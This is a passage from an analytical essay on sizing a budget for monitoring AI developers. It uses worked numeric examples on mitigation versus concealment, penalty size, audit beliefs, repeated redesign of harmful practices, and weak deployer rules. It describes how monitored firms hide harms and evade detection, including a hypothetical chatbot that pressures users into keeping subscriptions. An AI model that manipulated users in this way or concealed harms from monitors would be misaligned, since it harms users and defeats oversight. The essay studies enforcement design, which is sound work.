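Confusing mitigation with no reaction costs less than $1.5 million, because both call for a large budget. Confusing mitigation with concealment is much worse. A payer who spends $11.5 million on a developer that conceals leaves society worse off than with no monitoring, because the developer spends another $12.8 million hiding harms. A payer who spends only $1.4 million on a developer that would have mitigated gives up about $50 million in savings.

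If mitigation and concealment are equally likely, the best budget is about $5.2 million and the expected cost is $71.5 million. Spending more than $1.4 million is worthwhile if the chance of mitigation is above about 12 per cent, so a payer would need to be quite sure of concealment before stopping at that amount. Knowing which reaction to expect would lower the expected cost to $63.7 million. The payer could therefore spend up to $7.9 million a year on finding out, which is nearly as much as the monitor costs.

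The payer may also be able to change how the developer reacts. In this example, a dollar spent on mitigation reduces the developer's expected penalties as much as a dollar spent on concealment, so the developer has no financial reason to prefer either. If concealment became slightly more expensive, a developer that cared only about cost would put all its money into mitigation. Surprise checks, protection for whistleblowers and separate penalties for destroying records could all have this effect. Even if these measures cost $10 million a year, the total would be $48.4 million, compared with $88.9 million without them.

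Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that the theory of law enforcement largely ignored offenders' efforts to avoid being caught, although these are half of the problem in practice. Heyes (1994), one of the economists who had studied these efforts, described how firms in the United States and elsewhere reduced the "inspectability" of their activities when environmental inspectors were watching. A developer does something similar when it makes a model harder to monitor.

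### When a higher penalty makes things worse

If the penalty *F* is only $1 million, the first dollar spent on mitigation or concealment saves the developer at most 20 cents, so it does neither. The best budget is again $11.5 million, and the total cost is $66.5 million. The low penalty is better for society than the high one by $22.4 million a year if the developer would respond to the high penalty by concealing, but worse by $28.1 million a year if it would respond by mitigating.

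| Penalty per caught harm | Best budget if the developer mitigates | Total cost | Best budget if it conceals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $11.5m | $66.5m | $11.5m | $66.5m |
| $6m | $14.1m | $62.3m | $9.0m | $67.3m |
| $10m | $11.6m | $47.9m | $3.5m | $78.5m |
| $20m | $8.2m | $38.4m | $1.4m | $88.9m |
| $40m | $5.2m | $34.7m | $0.7m | $94.4m |

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found a more general form of the result in the last two columns. When offenders can pay to lower their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, found an exception in a model where offenders' avoidance and the government's detection spending reinforce each other. In that model, the highest possible fine is still best if avoidance depends more on how often penalties occur than on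 how large they are. The developer in the example responds only to the product *pF*, so doubling *p* has the same effect on how much it hides as doubling *F*.

In a model of price-fixing by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine can lead a cartel to spend more on avoiding detection and then to overcharge its customers by more. This happens only when there is a leniency programme, which reduces fines for those who confess. A regulator that offers developers a lower penalty for reporting their own harms should therefore check for more concealment when it raises the full penalty.

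For a developer that mitigates, heavier penalties at first justify more monitoring. The best budget rises from $11.5 million to $14.1 million as the penalty goes from $1 million to $6 million, because detection begins to change the developer's conduct. Above $6 million, higher penalties replace some of the monitoring and the best budget falls, as Becker's argument predicts. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) shows when each effect applies. If offenders' gains are spread evenly over a range, a larger maximum fine calls for more detection when the expected fine is below half of the harm, and less detection when it is above half. In Garoupa's extreme case, offenders have no money, so fines are zero and enforcement isn't worth any spending. Garoupa and Becker both leave out the value of stopping a harm in progress. The example here includes that value, so it still supports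 a large budget when the penalty is tiny. For a state whose largest fine is $1 million, raising the fine would probably justify a bigger monitoring budget.

Combinations of detection probability and penalty that give the same expected penalty also differ in how they affect innocent people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an organisation that audits people who may be gaming its decisions. In the model, these combinations deter gaming equally, but false accusations make some worse for society than others. If the organisation bears none of the harm from false accusations, it moves towards auditing almost nobody and imposing enormous penalties on those it accuses.

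### What the developer believes about the monitor

Everything above assumes that the developer knows *p*, but in practice it responds to what it believes *p* to be. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that deterrence weakens when the people being audited underestimate the chance of a check. If the developer in the example thought detection was half as likely as it was, it would behave as if the penalty were $10 million instead of $20 million. The best budget would rise to $11.6 million and the total cost to $47.9 million. Convincing the developer of the true figure would be worth about $9.5 million a year, and would cost little if the payer can publish test results without revealing what the monitor misses.

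Developers can also lose confidence in an inspector that is doing its best. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is working normally or lacks the capacity to carry out many audits. Either type of inspector can try to audit and fail, for instance because it can't get the data. Each period without an audit makes the firm think low capacity is more likely.

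Suppose an inspector with normal capacity that tries its hardest completes an audit in half of all quarters, while a constrained one does so in a tenth. The developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its inspector is constrained, so it puts the chance of an audit in any quarter at 42 per cent. After five quarters without one, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the inspector is constrained to about 83 per cent and lowers the expected chance of an audit to 17 per cent. The developer may then decide that violating the rules is worth the risk, even if the inspector has normal capacity and has been trying its hardest.

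One audit that finds nothing would raise the expected chance to about 31 per cent and improve the inspector's opinion of the developer. Lukyanov finds that, for a given average audit rate, raising a constrained inspector's rate can lower the expected loss, even though the best inspectors then audit less often. A budget that guarantees a few audits every year may therefore deter more than one that pays for many in good years and almost none in bad ones. The result assumes that the developer sees which quarters had no audit and that a finding ends the relationship, as when a regulator withdraws a product. It doesn't establish how often such a decline would occur.

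### When the developer keeps changing the violation

In the example, even a small monitoring budget saves something by catching harms. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a situation in which a small budget may save nothing. After a regulator detects a harmful practice and penalises the firm, the firm pays to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again.

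In their model, the firm either complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises the practice and then stops, or keeps redesigning the practice. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what separates these outcomes. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a month from a chatbot that pressures people into keeping their subscriptions. When the regulator recognises the practice, the firm pays $3 million and has to stop. It can then spend $2 million to develop a new way of applying pressure that the regulator doesn't yet recognise.

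If the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the current version each month, a version lasts ten months on average and earns $10 million. That is more than the $5 million combined cost of a redesign and the next penalty, so the company keeps redesigning. It stops only if the monthly chance exceeds 20 per cent, because a version then earns less than $5 million on average. Above 33 per cent, even the first version would earn less than the $3 million penalty, so the company never starts.

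| Monthly chance of recognition | What the company does | Months of harm | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | All of them | 0.6 a year |
| 15% | Redesigns every time | All of them | 1.8 a year |
| 25% | Stops after the first case | 4 on average | 1 in total |
| 35% | Complies from the start | None | None |

Raising the chance of recognition from 5 to 15 per cent triples the regulator's workload but leaves the harm unchanged, because the same harm resumes in a new form as soon as somebody catches it. This means *s* in the budget rule is zero below the 20 per cent threshold, and a regulator that can't afford to pass that threshold would do better to spend its money elsewhere. If developers need time to redesign, however, the harm falls, because users get some relief between versions.

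The limit on penalties makes repeated redesign possible. If the regulator could charge $30 million instead of $3 million, the company would stop redesigning once the monthly chance of recognition passed about 3 per cent. The other important assumption is that the company can change a practice more cheaply than the regulator can learn to recognise the new one. AI may make redesign cheaper. If it cut the cost of a redesign to $500,000, the threshold would rise from 20 to about 29 per cent, and a regulator with a 25 per cent monthly chance of recognising a practice would again face repeated redesigns. Jin and colleagues find the same effect in their full model.

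The threshold should be lowest for conduct that is expensive to change, such as a model's trained behaviour, and highest for filters and instructions. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article mainly about competition law, argues that an agency's success depends on how quickly it learns to recognise new patterns, and extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. A payer facing this kind of developer might get more from having analysts study how the last violation changed than from using the old monitor more widely.

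More detection can also overwhelm the people who review the flags. Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, the monitor's false-positive rate matters as much as how much it detects. *Queue & AI* (2026) explains how a backlog can lower the quality of review. Suppose a check takes time worth $50 and finds 80 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through costs $5,000. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 1.25 per cent. If a growing queue doubles the value of the reviewer's time, that threshold doubles to 2.5 per cent, and cases with a chance of error between the two thresholds go unchecked. In the budget formula, *p* would then rise more slowly with *m* than the payer expects, and might stop rising.

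### When rules for deployers make developers less careful

Monitoring one company may change how another behaves. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The researchers prove that a weak minimum for the deployer alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

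In the simplest case, the developer first brings the product to some level of safety and pays the square of that level. The deployer can then raise the level further and pays the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

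Now the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The developer realises that the deployer will have to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it contributes nothing, saves its costs and still receives half the revenue, for a profit of 0.245. The deployer does all the work at a cost of 0.2401 and keeps a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The requirement has therefore lowered safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

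With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and lower minimums in that range reduce it more. A minimum of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop that far. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer. At 0.60, for example, the developer has to contribute about 0.05 to keep the deployer in business, and the product's safety reaches 0.60.

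The division of revenue also affects which minimums backfire. If the developer receives 20 per cent of revenue, only minimums above 0.45 backfire, but if it receives 80 per cent, minimums above about 0.30 do. The developer has more to save when it would otherwise have done more of the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires for every split that gives both companies some revenue, and they find the same in simulations where safety and performance both matter.

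Regulating both companies avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1.0, the product reaches 1.0 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would like to agree to these levels without a regulator, but each would then gain by contributing less than it promised.

The result depends on the developer moving first and knowing that the deployer must make up any shortfall. The model also assumes that nobody breaks the rules and that enforcing them costs nothing, so it can't be used to work out how much monitoring to buy. But it does show that *q* in the budget rule depends on everyone who contributes to safety. A regulator that plans to monitor only hospitals' chatbots, for instance, should find out whether the companies that supply the models will do less safety work as a result.

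Other companies' reactions don't always undo the gain. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an independent audit leads the deployer to monitor less, but the developer still mitigates more because the audit puts pressure on it directly. By contrast, a weak rule for deployers lets the developer pass its work to someone else.

### Estimating the inputs

The detection curve is the easiest input to measure. Suppose a monitor that costs $3 million a year catches 45 of 100 failures that testers planted. If the curve has the shape *p* = 1 − exp(−*m*/*c*), then *c* is −3/ln(0.55), or about 5, as in the example. With only 100 planted failures, *c* could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 6.9, so the best budget for a developer that mitigates could be anywhere from about $7 million to $10 million. A second test at a different budget would show whether the curve has this shape.

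Audits need a different calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three annual audits. The second figure assumes that the auditor chooses the controls afresh each year and that the fault lasts throughout. It also overstates the value of the later audits, because a fault found in the third year has already had two years to do damage. The book recommends improving the chance of noticing a fault, which automated checks can do cheaply, over hiring more auditors.

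A single detection probability can hide large differences between harms. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) studies audits that protect users by adding random noise to statistics about harm. A developer that knows which statistics are noisy, and which ones the auditor seldom follows up, leaves more harm in the areas those statistics cover. The paper scores each harm by multiplying the rate of follow-up by the informativeness of the statistic. Suppose one harm scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and another scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the developer treated these scores as detection probabilities and the harms were otherwise alike, it would leave 3.6 times as many instances of the second harm. The payer should therefore estimate *p* separately for each serious harm.

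When there are only about two serious harms a year, counting them takes too long to show whether mitigation works. Mitigation in the example cuts the average from 2 to 0.62, but even at the old rate there is a 14 per cent chance of a year with no harms. Near misses are more useful because they are more frequent. If there are 50 for every serious harm, the same improvement would reduce them from 100 a year to 31, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The payer still has to find them independently of the monitor. Agarwal and colleagues suggest secretly reviewing a random sample of the outputs that the auditor did not flag, so that missed errors stay visible to whoever is in charge.

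The payer can estimate the cost of prevention, *k*, from a developer's past safety work. If spending another $5 million a year reduced harms by 40 per cent, *k* is 5/ln(1/0.6), or about $9.8 million. Developers know *k* best, but they have a reason to exaggerate it, since a high *k* makes strict monitoring look pointless. The penalty *F* is harder to estimate because most of it is lost business. The payer could look at how many customers left after earlier incidents, but a scandal that made the news would give too high a figure for ordinary failures.

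Finally, the payer has to estimate how much of the developer's reaction is concealment, which matters more than any other input. That requires changing the monitoring budget and observing how the developer responds. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) emphasises that a decision about monitoring also determines what data the payer will have for the next one. A payer who has always spent $1 million on this developer has never spent enough to make it react. Spending $4 million for a year would raise the detection probability to 55 per cent, which is enough to provoke a reaction. If the developer mitigated, near misses in the secret random sample would fall by about half. If it concealed instead, the sample would turn up as many near misses as before, but the monitor would flag fewer cases than its new detection rate implied.
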